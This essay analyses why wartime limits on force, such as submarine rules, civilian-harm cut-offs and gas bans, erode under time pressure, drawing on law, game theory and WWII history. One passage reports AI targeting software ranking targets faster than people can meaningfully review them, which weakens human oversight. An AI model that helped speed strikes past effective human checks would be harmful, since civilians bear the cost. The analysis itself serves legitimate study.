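# Why safety commitments erode under wartime time pressure, and how to design ones that hold

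## What counts as a safety commitment in war, and how one erodes

A safety commitment in war is a limit on the use of force that a state, an army or a company accepts before the moment of use. In the Second World War, the legal weight of two such limits was a poor guide to which would last. The United States had agreed by treaty that its submarines would not sink merchant ships without warning. The powers renewed that rule in 1936 "without limitation of time", as Mallison records in a study of naval targeting law, when the rest of the 1930 London Naval Treaty lapsed. At 5:52 p.m. Eastern time on 7 December 1941, the day Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the head of the US Navy, Admiral Harold Stark, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. The treaty still bound the country that afternoon, according to HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of the naval officer Joel Ira Holwitt's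 book on the decision. Neither side used poison gas on Europe's battlefields, though both held large stocks and the United States had not ratified the 1925 protocol against gas.

### The law, and the orders beneath it

Most such limits build on the law of armed conflict, the international rules on conduct in war, which come mainly from the Hague and Geneva treaties and from custom. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2017) sets out three basic rules for attacks.

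- Distinction: an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality: an attacker may not strike even a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
- Precautions: an attacker must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm down, and give warning unless circumstances do not permit it.

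Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, codified these rules. The ICRC holds that they are also customary international law, and so bind countries that never ratified the protocol, including the United States.

The proportionality rule sets no numerical limit, so two honest commanders can judge the same strike differently. The precautions rule depends on what is "feasible". IIHL (2021), a humanitarian law institute in Sanremo, divides the rule into seven duties, and feasibility qualifies both the duty to verify a target and the duty to choose weapons with care. A staff with two days can feasibly do much more than a staff with two minutes, so time pressure can reduce what the law requires without anyone breaking it.

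Carswell notes in the Red Cross's law journal that treaty law does not translate easily into coherent orders. Armies therefore issue rules of engagement, which are orders that specify when, where, how and against whom troops may use force. These orders may be stricter than the law but not looser.

In American practice, the defence secretary approves a standing set of rules of engagement, which commanders then adapt to each mission. On paper, these rules are easier to tighten than to loosen. According to *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in the US Army's handbook for military lawyers, only the president, the defence secretary or the commander of a whole region can approve measures that permit an otherwise restricted weapon or tactic. Lower commanders can add restrictions on their own authority, though they must report upward when they tighten rules that the secretary approved.

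By default, however, commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic unless someone has added a restriction. With a single decision, senior authorities can also declare a force hostile, which allows troops to attack its members because they belong to it, without waiting for a hostile act. The handbook warns lawyers that the rules "may be quite fluid" in an operation's first few days. Commanders are also likely to want the rules changed during that time.

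A civilian-harm limit sets, within these orders, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval or may not go ahead. US forces called theirs the non-combatant cut-off value. In BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, a former official said each level of expected deaths needed approval from a particular level of commander.

The numerical limit began, at least in part, as a way to fire sooner, though it later gained a reputation as a protection. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, told the trade newsletter Defense Daily that on 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, a military lawyer refused permission to fire on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because four unidentified people stood nearby, and Omar drove away. Some months later, by Gersten's account, the regional command began to set numbers in advance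 so that commanders would not have to argue with lawyers while a target escaped.

The command and the president set the cut-off values for expected civilian deaths, which ranged from 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq to zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. The Pentagon dropped these values from its doctrine in 2018. That year's targeting manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) rules out deciding a strike by a purely numerical process, but the most sensitive targets still go to the defence secretary or the president. Israel's army used its own numerical limits in Gaza.

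### The steps of a strike

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides a strike into six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain.

1. Find: sensors or troops detect something that may be a target.
2. Fix: analysts confirm what it is and where it is, and estimate how long it will stay vulnerable.
3. Track: sensors keep hold of it. If they lose it, the staff go back to step two.
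4. Target: the staff check it against the law, the rules of engagement and the list of protected sites. They choose a weapon, estimate civilian harm and obtain approval.
5. Engage: the order goes to the crew or operator, and the target's hostile identity gets a last confirmation.
6. Assess: the staff examine the result and may recommend a second strike.

The main human check is in step four, which can take longer than any other step. Slides from the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) divide the check into five questions. Can the staff positively identify the object? Are there civilians or protected sites within the weapon's reach? Would a different weapon or method spare them? If not, how many people will the attack injure or kill? Is that excessive for the gain, and must a higher commander decide? The fourth answer is an estimate,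 and according to the slides it does not account for weapon malfunctions or people who happen to be passing.

The time available to prepare a strike depends on whether it is planned. The Air Force's cycle for planned strikes usually starts 72 to 96 hours before the day of execution. For an unplanned strike, which doctrine calls dynamic, the staff may have minutes, so they carry out the steps at the same time. If the aircraft that spots a target can also shoot at it, the crew may skip the lengthy approval. According to the Air Force manual, compressing the process can mean less attention to fuse settings and angles of attack and a higher risk to bystanders. Officials told Military Times (2016) that the vast majority of American strikes in Iraq and Syria were dynamic.

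Gersten, who helped run that air campaign, told Defense Daily that discussions about exceeding the limit took hours when there was time. When there wasn't, he phoned the regional commander, General Lloyd Austin, sometimes in the middle of the night, and got a yes "100 times out of 100". Having to wake a general may still have kept officers from calling about doubtful targets. But Austin's approval no longer served as a second judgment on the strikes that did reach him.

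A human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each attack, and "on the loop" when the system can attack by itself and a person can only step in to stop it. If the person is late, distracted or unsure, a system with a human on the loop attacks anyway, while one with a human in the loop holds fire.

Neither phrase describes how carefully the person reviews a target. Tech Brew reported that the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting software, helped to pick and rank around 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026, or about one every 86 seconds. Vision of Humanity describes a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. It says the American commander appeared to confirm that the forces reached this rate by remarking that work which once took hours or days now takes seconds, but the remark doesn't include that figure.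 Many officers work in parallel, so these averages don't show how long any one of them spent on a target. But at this pace, a person could be in the loop for every strike and still contribute very little to each decision. This explains why witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

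### Four kinds of commitment

Commitments also differ in who can undo them, and how quickly.

| Kind | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty rule | Governments together; one alone can usually leave | Slowly. A state leaving Additional Protocol I must give a year's notice, and stays bound until the end of any war it is then fighting |
| National policy | A president, a defence minister or senior staff | As fast as they can sign a new one |
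| Operational order | Commanders, within the authority they hold | Hours, or one telephone call |
| Supplier contract | The company and its military customer | Days on paper, longer if the forces depend on the product |

The commitments in the slow rows depend on those in the fast ones. A submarine captain receives a treaty limit only as an order, and Stark replaced that order. Wisecup (2010), in *Execute Against Japan*, another review of Holwitt's book, notes that no document shows civilian leaders took part in the decision, although the HistoryNet reviewer doubts that President Roosevelt was unaware of it. Notice periods protect a rule from a government that wants to leave it lawfully, but they don't stop an admiral from radioing an order that breaks it.

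Contracts are the newest of the four and leave a private company to hold a limit against its own customer. The AI company Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model Claude, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, Tech Brew reported. President Trump told agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with it. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the military still used Claude in its attack on Iran. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic within days, but apparently could not do without Claude that quickly.

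### Five forms of erosion

A commitment can weaken while its text stays exactly the same. Erosion takes five forms.

- Open breach: a party breaks the rule while it still applies, as the US Navy did with the submarine rule in December 1941.
- Formal exit: a party leaves by the agreed procedure, as five European states, Finland and Poland among them, began to do in 2025 with the treaty banning antipersonnel mines.
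- Raised limit: the rule stays and its number goes up. From late 2015 American commanders could accept up to ten civilian casualties in several areas of Iraq and Syria, where they had previously accepted any only in very limited cases, Military Times reported.
- Reinterpretation: the words stay and their meaning moves. In February 1941 Stark told the admiral commanding in Asia to assume that Japan's military controlled all merchant shipping in designated zones, which turned every merchant ship there into a target.
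- Hollowing out: the rule stays, but the staff, time or information needed to follow it go. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had abolished the military's "civilian environment teams" and replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, while the laws of war remained in force.

One form of erosion can follow another. Stark's presumption about shipping came ten months before the open breach, and it got the fleet's commanders used to the idea. Some forms are also easier to see than others. A state that leaves a treaty has to notify the others, but the 2015 change became public only because six officials described it anonymously, and most of the American standing rules are secret. Hollowing out may be the hardest to prove, because it doesn't show in the written rule and any harm comes later. Human Rights Watch had not yet concluded that the Pentagon's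 changes unlawfully increased the danger to civilians, and said it would try to find out.

### Two kinds of time pressure

Time pressure in war takes two forms. Engagement time pressure comes from having only seconds or minutes to decide on one target, such as a machine-gunner firing on Iraqi troops from a rooftop in Ramadi with residents on the floors below. It affects a crew or a duty officer and leads to skipped checks. Campaign time pressure lasts days to months and comes from leaders' belief that slowness will lose the war. It affects generals and ministers, who have the time and authority to rewrite the rules.

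The submarine order belongs entirely to the second kind. Stark and the Navy's chief war planner had worked towards it for about a year, and no captain was facing a target when they decided.

Campaign pressure also has a serious moral argument behind it. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Defense Daily that a limit of zero civilian deaths "gives the gift of time to the enemy", and that the Islamic State used such time to commit atrocities. If he is right, a strict limit can lead to civilian deaths elsewhere. But the argument depends on the limit having lengthened the war, and Deptula gave no evidence of that in his remarks.

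Pressure for results across a campaign easily becomes time pressure on individual strike decisions. A command that wants more strikes per day leaves its staff less time for each, and a commander who wants quick results may pass approval down to officers who have only minutes. In 2015 the Pentagon gave the commander in Iraq authority previously held at a higher headquarters, partly because fleeting targets escaped while requests went up the chain. The link between the two pressures is explicit in American doctrine. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a commander in a major war may accept more risk to civilians to hit an enemy's weapons of mass destruction quickly, while a limited operation may call for slower and more detailed coordination.

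### When a commitment has held

A commitment held if it constrained behaviour when breaking it appeared to offer an immediate military gain, leaving aside any penalties for the breach. A limit that survived because of fear of retaliation or a court still held, since such fear is one of the ways a commitment works.

To pass the test, a commitment must have been kept when someone was tempted to break it. In 2014 American officers had pinpointed seven buildings in Raqqa that the Islamic State used as headquarters. The buildings were lawful targets, and commanders wanted to hurt the people inside. They left the buildings alone because bombs would have killed or wounded civilians nearby, a retired officer told Military Times, so that limit passes. The refusal to fire on Mullah Omar also passes, since the commander on duty wanted the shot and did not take it, but the episode led the command to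 design a way around the next refusal. A rule can hold on one occasion and weaken within months, so the result of the test depends on when it is applied.

Many limits are never tested. An army with no use for a weapon will easily keep a promise not to use it, so decades of perfect compliance are weak evidence that the army would keep the promise in a war it was losing.

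## Theories of why promises made in peace fail in war

A government can make a promise in good faith and break it a few years later because war has changed the consequences of keeping it. Scholars disagree about why this happens. Some point to incentives, some to the argument that necessity excuses a breach, and some to habits that form in organisations without anybody deciding to break a rule. These explanations lead to different predictions about which limits will fail and how soon.

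### Reciprocity as a repeated game

Reciprocity means keeping a limit because the other side keeps it, and expecting retaliation if one breaks it. Game theorists model it with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two armies choose each round whether to keep a limit or break it. Each gets R if both keep it and P if both break it. If only one breaks it, the breaker gets T, the temptation, and the other gets S. Because T > R > P > S, an army does better in a single round by breaking the limit, whatever the enemy does. Over many rounds it may not, because the enemy can retaliate.

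Suppose each army keeps the limit until it discovers a breach, and then abandons it for good. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight an army gives to the next round compared with the present one, and let k be the number of rounds before the enemy discovers a breach. An army that keeps the limit gets R in every round, a total of R/(1 − δ). An army that breaks it gets T for k rounds and P in every round after that, a total of [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ). Keeping the limit is at least as good when

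δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is the one-round gain from cheating (T − R) divided by the drop in payoff once the enemy responds (T − P).

If R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, and the enemy notices a breach after one round, δ must be at least 0.5. If T rises to 9, δ must be at least 0.75. If the enemy then takes two rounds to notice, δ must be at least about 0.87, the square root of 0.75. We can read δ as the chance that the contest will last another round. If a round is a month, a δ of 0.5 means that leaders expect two months of fighting on average, counting the present one. A δ of 0.75 means four months, and 0.87 means between seven and eight. Leaders who expect the fighting to end sooner than that have little reason to fear retaliation.

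War can change all three quantities in ways that make a breach more likely. T rises when a breach might win a battle or prevent a defeat. δ falls when a government doubts that it will survive for long. k can grow because fighting keeps inspectors and journalists away, and because a deliberate breach can look like an accident. Time pressure during a campaign raises T and lowers δ at the same time.

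But war can also make retaliation more frightening, which lowers P and makes the limit easier to keep. With T = 9 and a mutual breach worth −3 instead of 1, the threshold for a breach noticed after one round drops from 0.75 back to 0.5. So armies may find it easier to renounce a dreadful weapon than a moderately useful one. If one side can't retaliate, P is no worse than R for the other, and no δ below 1 satisfies the condition. Reciprocity therefore gives a strong army little reason to spare a weak enemy's civilians.

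The threat of retaliation does little to enforce a rule that a person must approve each strike. The enemy can't tell from a crater whether anyone approved the attack, so k, the number of rounds a breach stays hidden, may be as long as the war. Even a patient army (δ = 0.9) with a payoff from cheating of only 5 (T = 5) gains by cheating if it can hide the breach for seven rounds.

Meeting the condition means that a limit can last, not that it will. Mutual breach is also stable at any δ, so two patient armies may still fight without limits if each expects the other to breach. The simple version also does not easily explain why Germany did not use gas on the battlefield in early 1945, when its leaders had very little future left to protect. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro looks for the missing factor in military culture, meaning each service's beliefs about how to fight.

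### Why "no gas" is easier to hold than "some gas"

Unlike the armies in the game, real enemies often don't know which move counts as a breach, and they can seldom meet to settle it. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) took up this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He gave acquaintances puzzles in which they had to match a partner's answer without talking. When each had to divide $100 into two piles and won only if the piles matched, 36 of 41 split it evenly. Asked where to meet a stranger in New York, most chose Grand Central Station. People can coordinate without talking if one answer stands out and each expects the other to see it.

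Schelling thought that a bargainer making concessions to someone with conflicting interests needs to stop at a point that differs in kind from its neighbours, because otherwise nobody can explain why the concessions should end there. Someone who has demanded 60 per cent can retreat to 50 and hold firm, but if they retreat to 49, the other side will assume they will keep conceding.

Schelling argued that two enemies could settle on "no gas" more easily than on a partial limit, because it needs no interpretation. They might have agreed to allow gas only against soldiers, only in defence, only from shells, or only after a warning. Some of those rules would have made sense, and some might have been fairer, but each raises questions of how much, where and under what circumstances, and the enemies would have had to guess the same answers on the first try. Schelling saw the same pattern in Korea,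 where the line ran between atomic weapons and everything else, because no limit on the size of an atomic bomb would have been as obvious as a complete ban. Armies may also respect such a line because, if it is crossed, they may not find another in time to stop the war from widening.

Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* reproduces a passage in which Schelling argues that fear of retaliation with gas enforced the 1925 protocol in the Second World War. He says the protocol only gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose to, and does not by itself explain why the armies did not use gas.

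The submarine rule was less definite, because it left room to argue about what counted as a merchant ship. Civilian-harm limits have a similar weakness. Zero expected deaths is a natural stopping place, but ten stands out from eleven only because an order specifies it. Applying this idea within one army extends Schelling's argument, which was about enemies, but officers also need to guess what their colleagues and superiors will accept.

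A rule simple enough for both sides to recognise may favour one of them or burden both, and they may have to accept it because no other rule is available. Schelling wrote that the Korean War staying limited and gas going unused were better evidence that limits are possible than all his theory. In both cases the limits held, so they can't show how often clear lines fail.

He also explained why some promises never get made. A government may refuse to discuss limits in peacetime because it wants its enemy to fear an unlimited war. An army may therefore enter a war with no agreed limits on the most destructive weapons.

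### Commitment against flexibility

Many limits are rules a government sets for itself, not bargains with an enemy. A ministry that caps expected civilian deaths is restraining its own commanders, and often keeps the number secret. Economists study this kind of rule as a trade-off between commitment and flexibility.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, modelled a saver who sets a rule today for spending money tomorrow. Tomorrow the saver will know how much the money is needed, which nobody else can verify, but will also be tempted to overspend. Fixing the amount in advance would prevent the saver from using that knowledge, while leaving the choice open would allow overspending. They proved that the best rule sets a minimum level of saving, which caps spending, and that everyone above some level of need saves exactly that minimum. They applied the result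 to citizens who must restrain a government that knows more than they do about public services but overvalues them. A ministry and its commanders fit the same pattern if commanders know more about targets and care more about the mission than the ministry does.

An example simpler than their model shows the logic. Suppose a ministry believes that targets are spread evenly in value, from those that justify no expected civilian deaths to those that justify ten. Only the commander can tell how valuable each target is, and the commander always wants to accept two more expected deaths than the ministry would.

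- With no limit, every strike goes two deaths too far.
- If the ministry treats every target as worth five, it ignores everything the commander knows.
- With a ceiling of eight, the commander chooses freely up to that point. The ceiling binds only when the right number lies between six and ten, and the average of those is eight.

If the harm from an error grows with its square, the average harm is 4.0 with no limit, 8.3 with the fixed number and 2.9 with the ceiling. The ministry still accepts an overshoot of two on the lesser targets to use the commander's knowledge, but it makes no such concession at the top. A request for eleven or twelve is more than the ministry would grant for the best target in the war, so it can't be a reason to say yes.

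War can raise or lower the best ceiling. If stress doubles the commander's bias from two to four, the best ceiling falls to six. If the bias stays at two but the enemy fields more dangerous weapons, so that the right numbers run from five to fifteen, it rises to thirteen. Both changes are likely to happen together. A commander who wants a higher limit will point to the targets, and the ministry can't see how much of the request comes from the bias.

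A ceiling alone is the best rule only if needs are spread fairly smoothly. Where there are many minor targets and few vital ones, forbidding a middle band can do better, because most commanders in the band will drop to its lower edge and only a few will jump to the upper one. Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* corrects two of the original results and shows that the best rule may also include "money-burning", even at the very top of the range. Money-burning is a deliberate waste that makes an option unattractive to anyone who doesn't badly need it. Having to wake General Austin in the middle of the night was a burden of roughly this sort.

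Sometimes a superior can verify the commander's claim, but checking is a burden. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, found that when this burden is small enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent acts freely below the threshold, but above it must ask for a check and may then do whatever the facts justify. In the example, suppose that a check is as bad for the ministry as an error of one death. The best rule of this type sets the ceiling at one and checks every request above it, for an average loss of 0.9, against 2.9 for the plain ceiling. Once the burden of a check exceeds about 3.3, the plain ceiling does better. Halac and Yared also found that, when checks are very burdensome, it can be best to require them only for a middle range of requests.

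Under time pressure, checking is riskier because the target may leave while the lawyers study it. A verified escape clause therefore suits a strike planned over three days much better than one prepared in minutes. The check must also be able to end in a refusal, and none of Gersten's calls to Austin ended in one.

### Pleas of necessity

In these models the commander wants more freedom than the rule gives. Those who plead necessity claim that the rule doesn't apply at all when enough is at stake. Nineteenth-century German jurists had a slogan for this, *Kriegsraison geht vor Kriegsmanier*, meaning the necessities of war come before its customs.

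American judges at Nuremberg rejected the doctrine in the case of Field Marshal Wilhelm List, reported in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949). List commanded the occupation of Yugoslavia and Greece with too few troops to suppress the resistance. When he asked for more, the high command refused and told him to use harsher measures, and his forces killed thousands of people in reprisals. The tribunal held that commanders must follow the rules "even if it results in the loss of a battle or even a war". It said that if lawful measures failed, List could limit his operations or withdraw from part of the country.

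Another tribunal, which tried managers of the arms maker Krupp, gave a broader reason. In its judgment, excerpted in the ICRC's casebook, it described the laws of war as rules made for emergencies. Letting one side drop them whenever it judged its own situation critical would abolish them. The judges also observed, according to the trial record held by the Mazal Library, that the generals and statesmen who drafted the rules knew that one side must lose every war. The drafters therefore can't have overlooked the prospect of defeat.

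The same tribunal that convicted List acquitted General Lothar Rendulic on one charge where necessity could be a defense. In late 1944 his army retreated from Finland into Norway and destroyed nearly every house, road and port in the province of Finnmark. He expected a Soviet pursuit, but it never came on the scale he feared. The Hague rule on enemy property itself makes an exception for destruction that the war urgently requires. The judges asked only whether Rendulic could honestly have believed in the danger, given what he knew at the time, and decided that he could.

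Together, the rulings suggest that a rule is weaker under pressure if it contains an exception for necessity. Such a rule excuses a commander who breaks it out of honest fear, even if the fear is mistaken, and such fears are more common when time is short. A flat prohibition allows no such excuse. The duty to take "feasible" precautions is closer to the Finnmark rule than to the ban on killing hostages at will.

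The defence in the trial of the directors of IG Farben, a chemical company, tried another way around the law, arguing that total war had made the Hague rules out of date, according to the Mazal Library records. This argument does not depend on there being an emergency, and if it succeeds, the rules no longer bind anyone.

The judges in List's case also disagreed that only fear of reprisal enforces the laws of war. They noted that reprisals usually fall on innocent people, whereas a court can punish whoever gave the order. In the repeated game, a court reduces an individual's temptation to break the law. But trials come years later, if at all, and usually for the losing side. A general who expects to win, or who gives little weight to the future, may hardly consider the risk of trial.

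The philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a government may deliberately attack civilians in a "supreme emergency," a phrase he borrowed from Churchill. The danger must be both imminent and of an extraordinary kind, such as conquest by the Nazis, and there must be no other way to save the government's people. He thought Britain could claim this exception for bombing German cities while it stood alone, but not for most of the bombing that followed. In his view, leaders who act on the exception still do wrong and must bear the guilt.

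The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected that the exception favours states without a good reason. If a state may kill innocent people to prevent its destruction, a stateless people facing the same fate could claim the same right, and so could armed groups that most of Walzer's readers would call terrorists. Walzer replied that a political community carries a way of life from one generation to the next, and that its loss is worse than the loss of a number of individuals. That defence covers stateless communities as well as states, so it supports Coady's objection.

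However that dispute is settled, there is a practical objection to Walzer's exception. The leaders who decide whether an emergency is supreme are the people under attack, and they have strong reasons to believe that it is. The exception therefore works as an escape clause that no outsider checks. Walzer set a very high standard, but a leader who fears defeat will find it easier to meet than he intended.

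### Drift without a decision

In the explanations so far, someone chooses to break, bend or suspend a rule. Two studies of peacetime and near-peacetime disasters describe how a rule can stop working without anyone making that choice.

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, examined how two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. He called the cause "practical drift", the slow separation of what units do from what the written procedure requires. The operation had run for three years under rules that assumed every unit would have to coordinate closely with the others. On most days this was unnecessary, so each unit adjusted its routines to its own work. Helicopter crews entered the no-fly zone before the fighters had swept it, and used a different identification code from the one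 the fighters expected there. These habits caused no trouble for a long time, but when the aircraft met, each crew relied on the others to be following procedures that had lapsed.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, flights continued, and the next assessment started from the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". She stressed that most of the people involved were following the rules as they understood them.

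Drift differs from the incentive theories in its timing. A procedure can decay during quiet years, when nothing tests it, and then fail in the first days of a war, when everyone depends on it. Normalisation can also be fast in wartime. A staff that approves a doubtful strike and hears of no harm regards such strikes as normal by the next day, and staffs often hear of no harm because nobody has looked for it. Fear of retaliation does not prevent this, because nobody believes they are breaking a promise.

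Both books work backwards from a catastrophe, which makes drift easy to see but hard to measure, and neither shows how much drift is dangerous. Most organisations depart from their manuals every day, usually without disaster, and some departures are improvements.

### When loosening is right

The people who write a rule can't foresee where the enemy will hide its rocket launchers in a future war, how accurate their own weapons will be or how much harm a delay will do. A limit that spares the people beside a launcher may lead to more deaths in the town the launcher fires on. Deptula's complaint about a limit of zero is a specific case of this argument, and the ceiling that rises from eight to thirteen illustrates it with numbers.

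Even a good rule may sometimes be openly broken. Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, studied governments that can break their own borrowing limits and face only limited penalties. In practice, governments obey such limits about half the time. When penalties are weak and extreme needs are rare, the best rule is a strict limit that a government keeps in ordinary times and breaks in extreme cases, incurring the full penalty. If extreme needs are common, a looser limit from the start is better.

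The result seems to fit war only in part. Wartime penalties are weak, but the result depends on the government incurring the penalty for every breach, and an army that exceeds a civilian-harm limit often incurs none. Governments can also keep breaking a rule after the emergency ends. Halac and Yared mention Chile, whose government broke its budget rule in 2009 and whose next administration continued to ignore it.

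A change to a rule should be judged by whether the people who wrote it would have made the same change had they known the facts but felt none of the pressure. Nobody can observe this directly, but the direction of the changes gives some evidence. New information sometimes calls for a tighter rule, as when an army learns that a bomb misses more often than its tests suggested. If an army revises its limits many times during a war and every revision loosens them, it is probably responding to something besides information.

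## Submarines, city bombing and gas in the Second World War

The Second World War is a good test of these theories because the same enemies entered it with three limits of very different legal strength. A detailed treaty protected merchant ships from submarines, and a shorter one banned the use of gas. Cities had only the promises that governments exchanged as the fighting began. Germany dropped the submarine rule within about six weeks of the start of the war, and the United States did so within hours of entering it. The promises on cities broke down gradually over about a year, while the ban on gas held through the end of the war in Europe.

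### Three rules on paper

The London Protocol of 1936 held submarines to the same rules as surface warships. A captain could not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship resisted or persistently refused to stop. Lifeboats on the open sea did not count as safe. Germany joined in November 1936, and by 1939 nearly fifty states had done so.

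The limit on gas was older, and Germany had already broken it once. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague renounced projectiles designed solely to spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened nearly 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the French lines. Germany could argue that a cylinder is not a projectile. Both sides then used gas until 1918, and it killed about 90,000 people. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war, however it was released, though states could still make and store it. Britain and France reserved the right to reply in kind, and Japan and the United States had not ratified the protocol by 1939.

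No treaty covered bombing from the air. A commission of jurists drafted rules in 1923, but governments never adopted them. On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt asked the European powers to promise not to bomb civilian populations or unfortified cities, as long as their opponents also refrained. Britain, France and Germany agreed.

In *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), Jeffrey Legro asked whether the strength of such rules on paper predicted how long they would last. He scored each rule on specificity (how clearly it defines what it forbids), durability (how long it has existed and how well it has survived violations) and concordance (how widely governments accept it in treaties and diplomacy). The table shows his ranking and the main facts relevant to each score.

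| Limit | Specificity | Durability | Concordance | Legro's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | A step-by-step procedure for each encounter | Germany broke it in the First World War, but governments restated it in 1930 and 1936 | Nearly fifty states, including all the main naval powers | Strongest |
| Gas | A short ban on use, unclear about tear gas | Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Japan in China from 1937 | Most of Europe, but not the United States or Japan | Middle |
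| City bombing | "Unfortified" and "civilian populations" left undefined | No binding rule to inherit, and recent raids on cities in Spain and China | An exchange of promises in the first days of the war | Weakest |

### The strongest rule fails first

Britain declared war on Germany on the morning of 3 September 1939. That evening the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning, and more than a hundred people died. The submarine's captain, Fritz-Julius Lemp, said he had mistaken the darkened ship for an armed cruiser. German submarines were then under orders to respect the protocol. Hitler did not want to provoke the United States, and he responded to the attack by forbidding all attacks on passenger ships. His government denied that a German submarine had been there.

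The naval command then removed the protection in stages. In late September it let captains sink ships that used their radios when ordered to stop. On 17 October it let them attack any enemy merchant ship without warning, except for liners, and a month later it removed that exception.

German admirals justified this by pointing out that Britain was arming its merchant ships, telling them to ram submarines and having them report sightings by radio. These practices did make merchant ships a real danger to surfaced submarines. But in a memorandum of 15 October, the naval staff had also argued that measures likely to bring decisive success would have to go ahead even if international law did not cover them. That argument would have applied even if British merchant ships had been unarmed.

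Legro argues that the best rule, the submarine protocol, failed early because it conflicted with how the German submarine service wanted to fight. Its commander, Karl Dönitz, had trained his crews for a war on trade. The protocol's detail made it strong on paper but also hard to follow. A submarine that obeyed it had to surface, where one shell could leave it unable to dive, and wait while the merchant crew got away. A radio call could bring a destroyer in the meantime. A submarine captain had to give up surprise at every encounter, whereas an army could keep the ban on gas by leaving its gas shells in the depot.

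The protocol's wide acceptance was also weaker evidence of commitment than it seemed. Germany gave up little by joining because its submarine force was small at the time. Fear of retaliation also did little to restrain Germany, since the British navy could blockade German trade without submarines, while Britain depended on imports.

Britain had no comparable wish for a submarine war on trade. Legro's explanation, as summarized in Wikisum's *Legro* (unsigned student notes on his earlier 1994 article), is that the Royal Navy saw submarines as best suited to gathering intelligence and hunting other submarines, so Britain let a German breach pass. It did not allow its own submarines to sink ships without warning until the spring of 1940, and then only off Denmark and Norway.

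### How the promise on cities wore away

The promise to spare cities eroded gradually, not through a single order. German aircraft bombed Warsaw heavily on 25 September 1939, and thousands of civilians died in the siege. Germany argued that Roosevelt's wording did not cover Warsaw, a defended city that had refused to surrender. For the next seven months Britain and Germany mostly confined their raids on each other to ships and naval bases.

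This restraint ended in May 1940, when Germany attacked in the west. On 10 May German bombers lost their way and hit their own city of Freiburg, killing 57 people, and the German government blamed the enemy. Four days later German aircraft destroyed the centre of Rotterdam while the garrison was negotiating its surrender, and about 850 people died. On 15 May the British War Cabinet let Bomber Command, the air force's long-range bombing arm, attack industrial targets east of the Rhine, and about a hundred aircraft set out that night. The front in France was breaking, and ministers hoped the raids would draw German aircraft away from it. Bomber Command already had plans for attacking the Ruhr's industry, which it had been preparing since before the war.

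On the night of 24 August, some German crews dropped bombs on central London, against their orders. Churchill sent bombers to Berlin the following night. According to Wikisum, Hitler had overlooked similar British mistakes because the German air force was less keen on trying to win wars by bombing cities. After Berlin he announced reprisals, and mass raids on London began on 7 September. Legro argues in the 1994 article that a military treats an enemy's accident as a reason to escalate when escalation leads to the kind of war it already wants to fight.

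Accidents had little to do with Britain's last steps toward bombing whole towns. Its bombers flew at night to avoid fighters, and in the dark their crews could not find factories. In August 1941 a civil servant, David Butt, compared the crews' reports with photographs and found that only one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking a target had come within five miles of it. Britain had almost no other way to strike Germany directly, so it was reluctant to give up the raids. In February 1942 the Air Ministry told Bomber Command to focus its attacks on civilian morale, particularly that of industrial workers, which meant aiming at whole towns.

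American bombing of Japan changed in a similar way. In January 1945 General Henry Arnold, the head of the US Army Air Forces, replaced Haywood Hansell, who favoured precise daylight attacks on factories and had achieved few results. His successor, Curtis LeMay, used the same method for several weeks with little more success. On the night of 9 March he sent more than 300 aircraft to firebomb Tokyo, killing perhaps 100,000 people. Butt's figures and Hansell's replacement are both examples of campaign pressure. In each case the people in charge had weeks to consider the question but no permitted method that gave results.

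### Legro's eight cases

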